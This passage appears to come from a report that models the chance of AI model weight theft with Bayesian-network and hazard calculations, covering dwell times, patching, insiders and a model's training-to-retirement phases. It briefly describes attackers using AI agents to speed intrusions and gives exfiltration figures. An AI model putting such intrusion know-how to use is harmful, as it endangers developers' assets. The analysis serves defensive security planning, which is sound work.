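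The chance that theft comes before eviction is the theft rate divided by the sum of the theft and eviction rates, as in the race between attack and patch. With a median time to eviction of 14 days, this is 0.0167 ÷ 0.0662 = 0.25. With a median of 122 days, the eviction rate falls to 0.0057 a day and the chance rises to 0.75. If a third of such intruders are also never found, it is 0.83.

The 14-day figure includes the criminals who announce themselves, so it is a poor guide to a thief who wants to copy the weights unnoticed. The 122-day figure is a better guide because it describes intruders who try to stay hidden. An attacker who used the vCenter flaw in early September had about 75 days before the patch existed. With the 122-day median and the 60-day mean, the chance of a completed theft by then is 0.61, so in most cases even an administrator who installed the patch within an hour of its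 release would have been too late.

### Why a constant rate has the wrong shape

In a DBN whose tables don't change, an attacker who leaves a state with probability q per slice stays for exactly k slices with probability

(1 − q)^(k−1) × q

If the attacker's stay has the same probability q of ending in each slice, its length follows the geometric distribution that Murphy describes, and the most likely length is always one slice. With daily slices and a median stay of 14 days, q is 4.8%, so the stay has a 4.8% chance of ending on day 1 and a 2.5% chance of ending on day 14. A DBN that models theft as a single step likewise makes the first day the most likely day for the theft, even if the attacker still has to find out where the weights are.

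The overall distribution of dwell times must have a much longer tail than a single geometric distribution. If one with a median of 14 days described every intrusion, 0.2% of them would last longer than 122 days and almost none would last 400. But Mandiant's data include many espionage cases, and half of those lasted longer than 122 days.

Mixing two kinds of attacker, each with a constant eviction rate, can produce such a tail. In the mix from the median calculation, 22% of intruders have a median stay of 122 days and the rest have a median of 10 days. An intruder still undetected after 60 days has a 0.93 probability of being the long-stay kind. The mix has the same overall median of 14 days, but the chance that theft comes before eviction is 0.32 instead of 0.25, because the long-stay intruders succeed so often.

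The chance of theft should start low and rise as the attacker makes progress, while the chance of eviction should fall for intruders who have gone unnoticed for a long time.

### Extra stages and timers

The simplest way to correct the timing of theft is to split the wait into stages, as the position table does. If the 60 days consist of three stages with a mean of 20 days each, the most likely time for the theft moves from the first day to about day 40. The attacker must now complete all three stages before eviction. For the 14-day median, the chance of completing each stage before eviction is 0.05 ÷ 0.0995 = 0.50, and the chance of completing all three is 0.13. For the 122-day median, the chance of completing all three is 0.72.

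A timer node does the same job more directly. It counts the days since the break-in and has an arrow into the theft step, so the chance of theft can depend on the count. Suppose theft is impossible for the first ten days and then occurs at a constant rate, taking 50 more days on average. The mean time to theft is still 60 days, and the chance that theft comes first is 0.18 for the 14-day median and 0.74 for the 122-day median.

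Both repairs keep the Markov assumption, because the stage or the timer records the relevant history, but they add states. A timer that counts to 400 days multiplies the number of states for the attacker's position by several hundred, so a modeller would usually group the later days together.

### Semi-Markov models

A semi-Markov model does not assume that the attacker has a fixed chance of leaving a state. When the attacker enters a state, the model draws the length of the stay from a distribution the modeller chooses, then draws the next state. The attacker's future therefore depends on both the current state and the time already spent in it.

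For example, let the share of intruders still inside after t days be 14 ÷ (14 + t). Half are still there after 14 days, 10% after 122 days and 3% after 400. The daily chance of eviction starts at about 7% and is below 1% after 100 days. If theft occurs at a constant rate, with a mean time of 60 days, the chance that it happens before eviction is 0.32, the same as for the two-kind mix. Replacing 14 with 122 raises that chance to 0.73, slightly below the simple formula's result, because this curve also has more evictions in the first weeks.

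The curve is chosen for its simplicity, and two medians and a maximum aren't enough to show that it is the right one. Semi-Markov models are easy to simulate because the computer draws a duration only once per state. Exact calculation is harder because the forward step from one slice to the next depends on the time already spent in the state as well as the position, and tracking that time amounts to adding a timer.

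### Continuous-time Bayesian networks

The slice length in a DBN has to suit every variable. The DIVD attacker took over a session in 1.3 seconds, while BRICKSTORM intruders stay for more than a year. A model with one-second slices would need about 35 million of them to cover 400 days.

A continuous-time Bayesian network has no slices. Nodelman, Shelton and Koller (2013), in *Continuous Time Bayesian Networks*, a model that they first defined in 2002, give each variable a set of transition rates that depend on the current states of its parents. In a small version of the running example there are three variables:

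- "Detected" becomes true at 0.0495 a day while the attacker is inside.
- "Inside" becomes false at a rate of 1/7 a day once "detected" is true, and can't change before that.
- "Stolen" becomes true at 1/60 a day while the attacker is inside.

The attacker therefore keeps working for a week on average after the alarm. The chance of theft before detection is still 0.25. In the other 0.75 of cases, the attacker has a 0.10 chance of completing the theft before removal, so the total chance of theft is 0.33. For the 122-day median, the chance of theft rises from 0.75 to 0.77. This assumes that the attacker works no faster after the alarm, though an intruder who notices the defenders may well hurry.

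"Inside" and "detected" affect each other, which forms a loop. An ordinary Bayesian network forbids loops, but a continuous time Bayesian network allows them because a change in one variable affects the other's rates only from that moment on. Nodelman, Shelton and Koller (2012) show in *Learning Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* that allowing loops makes the structure easier to learn from data than that of a DBN. They add that these networks can fit a continuous process better than a DBN with one fixed step.

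Exact calculation on large networks is intractable, however, and Nodelman, Koller and Shelton (2012) offer an approximate method in *Expectation Propagation for Continuous Time Bayesian Networks*. Even without slices, each variable's waiting time is still exponential, which *Expectation Maximization and Complex Duration Distributions for Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* (2012) calls one of the major limitations of both continuous-time networks and DBNs. It proposes using more complex durations, which can be built from hidden stages like the three 20-day stages above.

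The running example gives these results for the chance that theft comes first:

| Model | Median dwell time 14 days | Median dwell time 122 days |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rates | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Theft in three stages | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| No theft in the first ten days | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Long-tailed stays | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Removal a week after detection, on average | 0.33 | 0.77 |

The choice of model hardly matters for espionage, where every version gives a probability of about three in four. When the attacker stays only briefly, the versions' results differ by a factor of two and a half, and the modeller has to decide which features of the attack are real.

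### Where the time to theft could come from

The 60-day mean is an assumption, and the dwell-time data can't replace it, because they record when defenders noticed the attacker and not when the attacker finished. One can instead estimate it from the individual steps of an attack. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into smaller steps that are either alternatives or all necessary. Kordy and colleagues describe the basic calculation, which gives each bottom step a value, such as the time it takes, and combines the values up the tree. The times of necessary steps add up if the attacker does them in sequence, but if the attacker can do them in parallel, they take as long as the slowest. Alternatives take as long as the fastest.

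These rules work for fixed durations but fail for averages. If two steps each take an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 20 days, and the attacker needs both and works on them in parallel, the mean total time is 30 days, although the rule for the slowest step gives 20. If either step is enough and the attacker tries both at once, the mean is 10 days. Timed attack trees avoid this error by giving each step a full distribution and combining them into a distribution of the time an uninterrupted attacker takes to reach the goal. That distribution can be used for the theft time in the race, but a tree that contains only attack steps doesn't model eviction.

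Time-to-compromise models supply the times for the bottom steps by estimating how long an attacker of a given skill needs to break into one component, considering whether an exploit already exists. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the attacker has a working exploit and needs a day on average, a 50% chance that they have to write one and need six days, and a 20% chance that they have to find a new flaw and need 60 days. The mean is 15.3 days, of which the search for a new flaw contributes 12. Using a single constant rate based on this mean gives the attacker a 6% chance of success on the first day, while using a separate constant rate for each case gives 27%.

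AI may be shortening all of these times. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an intrusion that an attacker using AI agents compressed into less than 10 hours. The agents mapped the network, raided source-code repositories and seized master keys to the victim's cloud AI infrastructure, and the attack needed no new zero-day. The running example is sensitive to this:

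| Mean time from foothold to theft | Theft first, median dwell time 14 days | Theft first, median dwell time 122 days |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 60 days | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 7 days | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 10 hours | 0.98 | 0.998 |

Unit 42's case is a single incident from a company that sells defences, and stealing keys and source code differs from copying a large set of weights. But if the mean time to theft were 10 hours, defenders would need a median time to eviction of about seven hours to have an even chance of stopping the thief, and DIVD's staff started to respond after 19 hours.

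## Adding up risk over weeks and years

An intrusion succeeds if the attacker takes the asset before being evicted. Over a year, a network may suffer no intrusions or several, some through flaws that nobody knows about today. The cumulative compromise probability combines these possibilities into one figure, the chance that someone has taken the asset at least once by a given date.

### One minus a product

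Engineers face the same problem with vibrating structures. In *Time-variant reliability using time-dependent surrogate models*, Marelli, Schär and Sudret (2026) distinguish the instantaneous probability of failure, at one moment, from the cumulative probability of failure at any time in a period. A turbine tower that bends past its limit for one second has failed, even if it stands straight for the rest of the year. Likewise, if an attacker copies a file, the data has been stolen even if the system is secure afterwards.

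Let h₁ be the chance of a theft in the first time slice, h₂ the chance of a theft in the second slice given that none happened in the first, and so on. The asset is still safe after n slices if it survives the first slice, then the second, and so on to the last. Therefore

P(stolen by slice n) = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

With hazards of 1%, 2% and 4% in three successive weeks, the risk of compromise over the whole period is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96, or 6.9%. If the hazards are all equal and the time slices are short, the formula becomes the survival formula from the bicycle example. The hazards can also vary freely. For example, *Modeling Failure Priors and Persistence in Model-Based Diagnosis*, a 2013 paper on faulty devices, starts from a constant rate and then allows a higher one early in a device's life.

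The formula requires each h to be the chance of theft given that no theft has happened yet, but the weeks don't have to be independent. Most mistakes in adding up risk come from using some other number for h.

### The "ever stolen" node

A DBN with the one-way "ever stolen" node introduced earlier produces the right hazards automatically. In an illustrative DBN with weekly slices, an attacker who is outside has a 2% chance of getting in each week. An attacker who was inside last week has a 10% chance of being thrown out this week and, separately, a 20% chance of copying the asset. The attacker starts outside.

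| Week | Outside, nothing stolen | Inside, nothing stolen | Ever stolen | Hazard of theft that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.962 | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.0040 |
| 3 | 0.945 | 0.044 | 0.011 | 0.0068 |
| 4 | 0.930 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.0088 |
| 12 | 0.826 | 0.061 | 0.113 | 0.0136 |

In week 3, the chance of "ever stolen" is the week 2 value of 0.004 plus 0.2 × 0.034, which gives 0.011. The hazard for week 3 is 0.2 × 0.034 divided by 0.996, the chance that nothing had been stolen before. Putting all twelve hazards into the product formula gives 0.113, the same as the node's value in week 12.

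Now suppose a modeller has only a snapshot for each week, the chance that an attacker is inside at that moment. It rises from 0.02 in week 1 to 0.13 in week 12. There are several tempting ways to combine the snapshots:

| Calculation over twelve weeks | Result |
|---|---|
| "Ever stolen" node | 0.11 |
| Chance that an attacker was inside at least once | 0.22 |
| Sum of the twelve snapshots | 1.04 |
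| One minus the product of (1 − snapshot) | 0.67 |
| Product formula, with 20% of the previous week's snapshot as the hazard | 0.17 |

The sum of 1.04 is the average number of weeks with an attacker inside, not a probability. The 0.67 comes from treating an intruder who stays for ten weeks as ten separate chances of a break-in. The 0.17 uses the product formula and the correct 20%, but the snapshot includes intruders who have already copied the asset, and the calculation treats them as if they could still steal it for the first time. By week 11 the chance that an attacker is inside is 0.13, but only 0.07 in the cases where nothing has been stolen.

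In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) call Bayesian-network estimates of compromise "snapshot models of risk". That description is fair for static networks, and it would also be fair for a DBN if its user reads only the "inside now" node.

Some models report a long-run average instead. *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems* (2016) gives a machine's steady-state compromise probability as its mean time compromised divided by the mean length of a full cycle, from secure to compromised and back. In the illustrative network, attackers stay inside for 10 weeks and outside for 50 on average, which gives 10/60, or one-sixth. A network where attackers stay inside for one week and outside for five on average has the same long-run share. Over twelve weeks, starting clean, the chance of at least one intrusion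 is 22% in the first network and 93% in the second. The long-run share can therefore help in planning for downtime, but it doesn't measure the risk of a theft.

A modeller who simulates attack histories instead of calculating the risk exactly can estimate it as the fraction of histories in which "ever stolen" becomes true at any point. Estimating the chance of a rare theft takes many histories. Marelli and colleagues, who estimate structural failure in the same way, put the number needed at 100,000 or more. If the chance of theft is 1 in 1,000, about 100 of 100,000 histories will include a theft, and the estimate is typically off by about 10%.

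### Flaws that are not on the list yet

An attack graph contains only known flaws. Muñoz-González and colleagues say that a newly discovered flaw requires a new graph, and Abraham and Nair let the same six flaws age for up to 300 days without adding new ones. If no flaws are added, the estimated risk levels off over a long period. For example, if a network has one open flaw with a 0.263 chance of leading to a foothold, and the foothold has a 0.25 chance of leading to theft, the total risk of theft is about 7% over either one year or five.

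Older models of vulnerability discovery have a similar limitation. They assume a program has a fixed set of flaws, so fewer remain as researchers find them. According to *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), this suits stable software, but frequent releases, dependency updates, and gradual configuration changes all add new flaws.

Models usually represent the arrival of new flaws as a Poisson process, in which flaws arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate. At 4 a year, the chance that no new flaw arrives is 33% over 100 days and 2% over a year. A DBN can include future flaws as spare nodes, each of which starts in the state "does not exist yet". When a flaw arrives, it fills the next spare node, which then has its own life state, patch and arrow into the attack step. Ten spares are enough for a year at this rate, since the chance of more than ten arrivals is 0.3%.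 A simulation can create each flaw when it arrives, so it doesn't need spare nodes.

Cosandal uses such arrivals in the queue model mentioned earlier, where each flaw waits for the patching team once the defender has found it. If the team can fix μ flaws per unit of time and γ arrive, the average time from the defender's discovery to the finished patch is 1 ÷ (μ − γ). With a capacity of 1, this is 5 units of time when arrivals are 0.8 and 10 when they are 0.9. An eighth more flaws therefore doubles the average time each one stays open after discovery, and the risk grows faster than the number of flaws. The running example leaves out this effect because it keeps the patching time fixed.

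In the paper's numerical example, doubling the speed of both sides raises the average number of exploits per flaw from 34 to infinity. According to the paper, the average is infinite because rare flaws stay open for an unusually long time and attract enormous numbers of attacks. This doesn't mean that theft is certain, because when a thief needs to copy an asset only once, the ten-thousandth exploit of a flaw adds almost nothing to the risk.

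### The running example completed

Suppose that 4 serious flaws a year appear in a company's edge devices, the machines such as firewalls and VPN appliances that connect its network to the internet. This number is illustrative. Each flaw has a 0.263 chance of giving an attacker a foothold, from the race between attack and patch. Each foothold leads to theft with a chance of 0.25 if the median dwell time is 14 days and 0.75 if it is 122 days. (Before rounding, the two figures are 0.252 and 0.746, and the calculation below uses those.)

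The average number of thefts a year is

4 × 0.263 × 0.252 = 0.265, or 4 × 0.263 × 0.746 = 0.785

If flaws arrive as a Poisson process and each one leads to theft independently with the same chance, the thefts are also a Poisson process, with a lower rate. The chance of no theft is then exp(−average number of thefts). For averages of 0.265 and 0.785 thefts per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − exp(−0.265) = 23% and 1 − exp(−0.785) = 54%. Multiplying the averages by 100/365 gives 7% and 19% for 100 days.

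If exactly four flaws arrived every year, the yearly figures would be 24% and 58%. Random variation in the number of flaws lowers them slightly because a year with few flaws reduces risk more than a year with many flaws increases it.

This simple formula treats a theft as happening on the day of the break-in, but an attacker who gets in on day 95 will probably not have found and copied the asset by day 100. The correction uses k, the theft rate plus the eviction rate, which is 0.0662 a day for the 14-day median and 0.0223 a day for the 122-day median. Footholds that end in theft do so after 1/k days on average, or 15 and 45 days respectively. Both are shorter than the 60-day mean because defenders evict many of the slow thieves before they finish.

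For a period of T days, the number of days that count towards theft is

T − (1 − exp(−k × T)) ÷ k

We multiply this by the average number of thefts per day and use the survival formula as before.

| | Median dwell time 14 days | Median dwell time 122 days |
|---|---|---|
| Average thefts per year, ignoring the delay | 0.265 | 0.785 |
| Days that count, out of 100 | 85 | 60 |
| Days that count, out of 365 | 350 | 320 |
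| Risk over 100 days, simple formula | 7% | 19% |
| Risk over 100 days, with the delay | 6% | 12% |
| Risk over a year, simple formula | 23% | 54% |
| Risk over a year, with the delay | 22% | 50% |

The delay hardly changes the yearly figures, but it removes more than a third of the 100-day risk from espionage.

The figures with the delay also assume that no attacker is inside on day 1 and that footholds occur at the full rate from the start, which means some older flaws are still unpatched. A company's risk could be lower if it patches everything first, or higher if an attacker is already inside. With a 122-day median and footholds at the rate above, a network that has been running for years has an average of 0.51 intruders inside at any time and a 40% chance of having at least one. With a 14-day median, that chance is 6%.

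| Situation on day 1 | 100 days, 14-day median | 100 days, 122-day median | One year, 14-day median | One year, 122-day median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All known flaws patched, nobody inside | 3% | 6% | 20% | 44% |
| Usual number of open flaws, nobody inside | 6% | 12% | 22% | 50% |
| Usual number of open flaws, usual chance of an intruder | 7% | 37% | 24% | 66% |

The bottom row applies when a company adds a new asset to an old network. Over 100 days, an intruder already on the network is a larger threat than all the flaws that appear afterwards. Searching for intruders before adding the asset could therefore reduce the 100-day espionage risk from 37% to 12%, if the search found them all.

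### When the rate itself is uncertain

So far, every rate has been a known number. Suppose instead that a company's defences are equally likely to stop every thief or to leave a 10% chance of theft each year, so the chance averages 5% a year. Over five years, a known rate of 5% gives a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% chance of at least one theft. The uncertain rate gives half of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 20.5%.

The average of the cumulative risks is lower because only the first theft counts. In the 10% case, some of the risk in the later years falls on an asset that thieves already have. This follows from Jensen's inequality: the average of an upward-bending curve's values is higher than the curve's value at the average input. The chance of surviving several years, plotted against the yearly risk, is such a curve. *A Tale of Two Pathways to Gompertz Mortality* (2026) applies the same inequality to human lifetimes,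 showing that a group of people with mixed frailty lives longer on average than a uniform group with the same average frailty.

If a system's yearly compromise rate stays the same but has an even chance of being 0% or 50%, its five-year risk is 48%. A known rate of 25%, which is the average of the two, gives 76%. The difference is small when all the possible rates are low.

Because the rate is uncertain, the company can also learn from what happens. This effect is well known in medical statistics. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *How to interpret hazard ratios*, describe an imaginary trial in which half the patients have a hazard of death of 0.5 per unit of time and the other half 0.1. The hazard for the whole group starts at 0.3 and, by their formula, falls to 0.15 at time 5 and 0.11 at time 10. No patient's own hazard changes, but the high-risk patients die sooner, so the survivors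 are increasingly low-risk. Bartlett and colleagues add that they chose extreme numbers and that the effect is smaller when the event is rare.

After a company goes one year without a theft, the probability that its true yearly rate is 10% falls from 0.5 to 0.45 ÷ 0.95 = 0.474, and its risk for the next year falls from 5% to 4.7%. The yearly hazards over the five years are 5.0%, 4.7%, 4.5%, 4.2% and 4.0%. The product formula combines them into the same five-year risk of 20.5%, so it remains exact as long as each hazard is updated for the earlier years without a theft.

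This learning is only justified if the company would have noticed a theft. Suppose it notices each theft with some fixed probability, in the year when the theft happens. After five years without any sign of one:

| Chance of noticing a theft | Risk of theft in the sixth year | Chance that a theft has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 80% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 50% | 4.4% | 10% |
| 0% | 5.0% | 20.5% |

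A company that can't detect a theft learns nothing from five years without an alarm, so the chance that it has already lost the asset is still the full 20.5%. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so a developer could easily be near the bottom of this table. Even with reasonable monitoring, a quarter without an alarm is weak evidence of safety. If the median dwell time is 122 days, an intruder has a 57% chance of staying undetected for 100 days.

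Bismut and Straub (2021), in *Optimal Adaptive Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Systems*, use a DBN to estimate the reliability of a steel frame that weakens under repeated loading. When inspections bring new information, they update the model and work out a new inspection plan for the rest of the frame's life. For a computer network, the equivalent of an inspection is a deliberate search for intruders. The more likely a search was to find an intruder, the more a search that finds nothing lowers the estimated risk of compromise.

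Yun and colleagues studied 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects from December 2016 to May 2024 and found that many more flaws stayed open for very long periods than an exponential curve predicts. They prove that such long tails link the number of open flaws at distant times, and they warn that short observations may not show the true level of risk. If the median is 43 days, an exponential curve leaves almost none of today's open flaws open after a year, as calculated earlier, but a long-tailed curve of the kind their proof covers could leave 41% open. The data record when projects fixed their own code, so companies that still have to install the fix may be slower. In the long-tailed case, the company faces many of the same flaws this year and next, so two quiet years are weaker evidence of low risk than two independent tests would be.

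### Shared flaws and persistent attackers

The running example treats every flaw and every foothold as an independent event, but real ones have causes in common. A common cause can lower the cumulative risk if it only clusters the same number of thefts together, or raise it if it also adds new ones.

Suppose the four flaws a year come in two pairs, each pair in the same product, and both flaws in a pair always have the same outcome. The average number of thefts stays the same, but they now come two at a time. By the simple formula, the yearly chance of at least one theft falls from 23% to 12% for the 14-day median and from 54% to 32% for the 122-day median, because the second theft in a pair is redundant.

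Something similar happens within the life of a single flaw. The example assumes that an unprotected machine faces a 0.005 chance of compromise every day. But perhaps half of all flaws can't be exploited in this company's configuration and the other half carry a 0.01 daily chance. The average on the first day is the same, yet the chance that a flaw leads to a foothold falls from 0.263 to 0.21, because each day without a break-in makes it more likely that the flaw can't be exploited.

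A persistent attacker, however, can cause thefts that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose an evicted attacker has kept a password or a map of the network, and comes back 30% of the time with the same chance of success as before. The probability that a foothold eventually leads to theft then rises from 0.25 to 0.32, or from 0.75 to 0.81, and the yearly risk rises to 29% or 57%. Eviction that leaves the attacker with working credentials reduces risk by less than the race formula implies.

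The kind of attacker may also stay the same from one intruder to the next. If each intruder is equally likely to be of the 14-day or the 122-day kind, independently of the others, the yearly risk is 38% with the delay included. If the company faces only one kind, and doesn't know which, the risk is 36%. Over five years the gap widens, with risks of 92% and 85%.

A DBN can represent these cases with a shared node, as it did for the ten machines earlier, but carried from slice to slice. The node might record whether the flaw is exploitable here, what kind of attacker is interested in the company, or whether an evicted attacker still has a password. The "ever stolen" node then gives the right total without further correction. If a modeller leaves these nodes out and multiplies the weekly probabilities as though the weeks were independent, the answer can be too high or too low, and the output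 won't show which.

### Which inputs change the answer most

To compare the inputs on equal terms, we can halve and double each one while holding the others fixed. The figures below are for one year, with the delay included and no attacker inside on day 1. The starting points are 22% and 50%.

| Input (starting value) | 14-day median: halved, doubled | 122-day median: halved, doubled |
|---|---|---|
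| Serious flaws per year (4) | 12%, 40% | 29%, 75% |
| Attack rate on an exposed machine (0.005 a day) | 13%, 34% | 32%, 67% |
| Median time to patch (43 days) | 15%, 32% | 35%, 65% |
| Mean time from foothold to theft (60 days) | 34%, 13% | 57%, 40% |
| Median dwell time (14 or 122 days) | 14%, 33% | 43%, 54% |
| Days of attacks before the patch exists (7) | 21%, 24% | 48%, 53% |

The number of flaws has the largest effect in both columns, followed by the attack rate. The week of zero-day attacks has the least effect, but it would matter much more for a company that patches within days, as in the earlier three-day case.

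The inputs can be uncertain by much more than a factor of two, though. The two published medians for dwell time, 14 and 122 days, differ by a factor of nine, and moving from the shorter to the longer raises the yearly risk from 22% to 50%. Published medians for patching time range from 9 to 87 days. Over that range, the yearly risk rises from 9% to 32% with the 14-day dwell time and from 22% to 66% with the 122-day dwell time.

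The attack rate is even less certain, because no published source gives the daily chance that attackers compromise one particular exposed machine. The yearly risks are 3% and 8% if the true rate is ten times lower than 0.005, and 55% and 89% if it is ten times higher. Higher rates are plausible for some flaws. Cosandal cites a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The agents made their first real break-in within four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 exposed installations in 48 countries. The attack rate is therefore by far the largest source of uncertainty. The number of serious flaws has not been measured either, but a company can at least count the past flaws in the products it uses.

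A shorter time from foothold to theft could change the ranking. If it fell from 60 days to the 10 hours considered earlier, almost every foothold would end in theft. The yearly risk would then be about 65% with either dwell time, which is the chance of at least one foothold in a year. Detection at the speeds in Mandiant's data would make no difference, and only the number of flaws, the attack rate and the speed of patching would still affect the risk.

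## A training run and a deployment lifetime as periods of exposure

In the running example, the defender protects one unchanging asset on one unchanging network. But an AI model's weights change throughout training, move to new machines when the developer starts selling access, and often stay in storage after sales end. To model weight theft, we split the calendar into phases and give each phase its own inputs.

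### Four phases

During training, thousands of processors adjust the weights in small steps. The developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. When training ends, staff test the model and use it in their own research. The developer then serves it to the public by running it on machines that answer customers' requests. At retirement the developer stops serving the model but may keep the weights.

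| Phase | Where the weights are | Who can reach them | Inputs that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One or a few large clusters, and checkpoint storage | Training and infrastructure teams | Slow patching; the value of the weights rises |
| Internal use | Research and testing machines | Many researchers and the AI agents they run | More accounts; value at its highest |
| Public serving | Every data centre that answers requests | Operations staff, sometimes a cloud provider's staff | More machines, more flaws, more exposure to the internet |
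| Retirement | Storage, including backups | Few people, if the developer trims the access list | Fewer flaws, perhaps less monitoring; value falls |

This is a typical arrangement, and a modeller would replace it with the developer's own inventory. The system in the training row can be very large. OpenAI used more than 100,000 processors at one of its Stargate sites to build GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The slow patching rates for network equipment are the better guess for machines that rarely stop.

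*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that many people have access to a large language model's weights because training it takes many teams. It predicts that attackers will first target the weights after post-training, the later stage that makes a raw model useful.

The phases of different models overlap. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI restarted a large, paused training run for future versions of Astra, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it released Astra. A DBN for such a company needs separate phase variables for each model version but only one set of variables for the attacker's position, because an intruder who gets in through the serving machines may find the next model's checkpoints on the same network.

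### How long each phase lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that training runs for notable models have grown longer by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. In a separate analysis of 38 models that were among the five largest of their time, it estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that frontier runs will reach this limit around 2027 (with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029). A 100-day run growing by a factor of 1.2 a year would take five and a half years to reach nine months, so runs for the largest models must be lengthening faster than that or starting from more than 100 days.

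After the limit, developers could keep adding computing power by using more chips or spreading a run across more clusters. A nine-month run at one site may give a thief about the same opportunity as a three-month run at three sites. The model therefore needs to include the number of sites as well as the number of weeks.

The internal phase is short but hard to date from outside. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described test evidence for Astra on 18 August, 16 days before Astra was released, so the internal phase lasted at least that long.

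Public serving can last for years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Service can also end in stages. If a developer removes a model from its chat product but still sells access to programmers, the weights remain on the serving machines, so the modeller shouldn't start the retirement phase yet.

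The storage period after a model is retired may have no planned end. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" (quoted in Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). Its reasons include research and the possible welfare of the models. Retirement saves the cost of serving a model, but the stored weights can still be stolen. If Anthropic lasts another twenty years, Opus 3 will spend about eleven times as long in storage as it spent in service.

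### What is known about the chance of theft

Durations are useful only with a hazard for each phase, and nobody can estimate those hazards by counting thefts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence of a low hazard because, as with the company that can't detect a theft, thefts may have gone unnoticed.

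*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, a US research organisation, is the main reference on how model weights could be stolen. It identifies 38 ways to attack and matches five levels of attacker, from criminals looking for easy money to well-funded states, with five security levels, according to a summary of the same name from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND groups the attacks into nine categories. The first, "running unauthorized code", includes exploiting both zero-days and flaws that already have a patch, according to *Picking AI's Brain* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Most of the network described in the earlier sections, including its life states and patch nodes, therefore covers only part of one category. The hazard for a phase should also include routes that need no software flaw, such as stolen passwords and dishonest staff.

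RAND has since applied the same scheme to the know-how behind AI models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list 44 ways to steal it. They point out that a developer can keep weights on central servers, but not what its researchers know. The experts they consulted rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every level of attacker.

Neither scheme gives a hazard rate, since a feasible attack may happen this week or never. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, adds a period by defining each level as a 95% chance of withstanding an attacker of matching strength who tries to steal the weights within two months. A DBN can use that figure directly, because a 5% chance of theft in two months is about 2.5% in one month.

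If such an attacker is always trying, and each two-month attempt is independent and has a 95% chance of failing, the chance of theft is 10% over a four-month training run and 43% over 22 months of service. The developer would still meet the standard in every two-month period. The 43% is probably too high, since uncertainty about the true rate lowers the total, as in the previous section. Even so, a security level doesn't measure lifetime risk.

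The level also depends on the attacker. Dean, following RAND, describes a level 3 attacker as a team of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and a level 4 attacker as a state-sponsored operation with about a hundred people and up to $10 million. He placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 at the end of 2024. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, published in December 2026, cites a Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below level 3. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't verify its report. If the report is right, the 95% applies at best to criminals and insiders, and the chance against a determined state is lower by an unknown amount.

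Developers' own standards are even vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic standard that aims to make the company "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies, its own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard excludes states that build new attacks for one target. The evaluation criticises the lack of a numerical threshold. Without one, a DBN cannot be used to test whether the standard is met, since "highly protected" could mean a yearly risk of 0.1% or 10%.

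### People with legitimate access

An employee who can already open the files starts in the position table's row for access to the asset. Dean assumes that at the end of 2024 about 1,000 employees of a leading US developer could work with the weights. He also assumes that 0.5% of people with privileged access to research secrets are leaking them to a rival state, a figure loosely based on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. If each person with access to the weights independently had the same 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one compromised person would be 99% among 1,000 people, 39% among 100 and 10% among 20.

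The 0.5% is a guess, but the comparison between the three groups doesn't depend much on it. RAND's report and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) both recommend reducing the number of people with access, but progress may be slow. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, former staff complain that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. In October 2026 US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. The charge concerns conversations, not weights, but background checks on outsiders wouldn't have stopped an employee.

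*AI Security Priorities* warns that one insider could take years of research in minutes. That is plausible for documents, but weights are far larger. Dean compares leaking about one kilobyte of secrets a month with leaking about two terabytes of weights a month, which requires a continuous transfer of roughly 0.8 megabytes a second. A developer can slow the copying by limiting the traffic that leaves its data centres, which gives defenders time to catch the thief.

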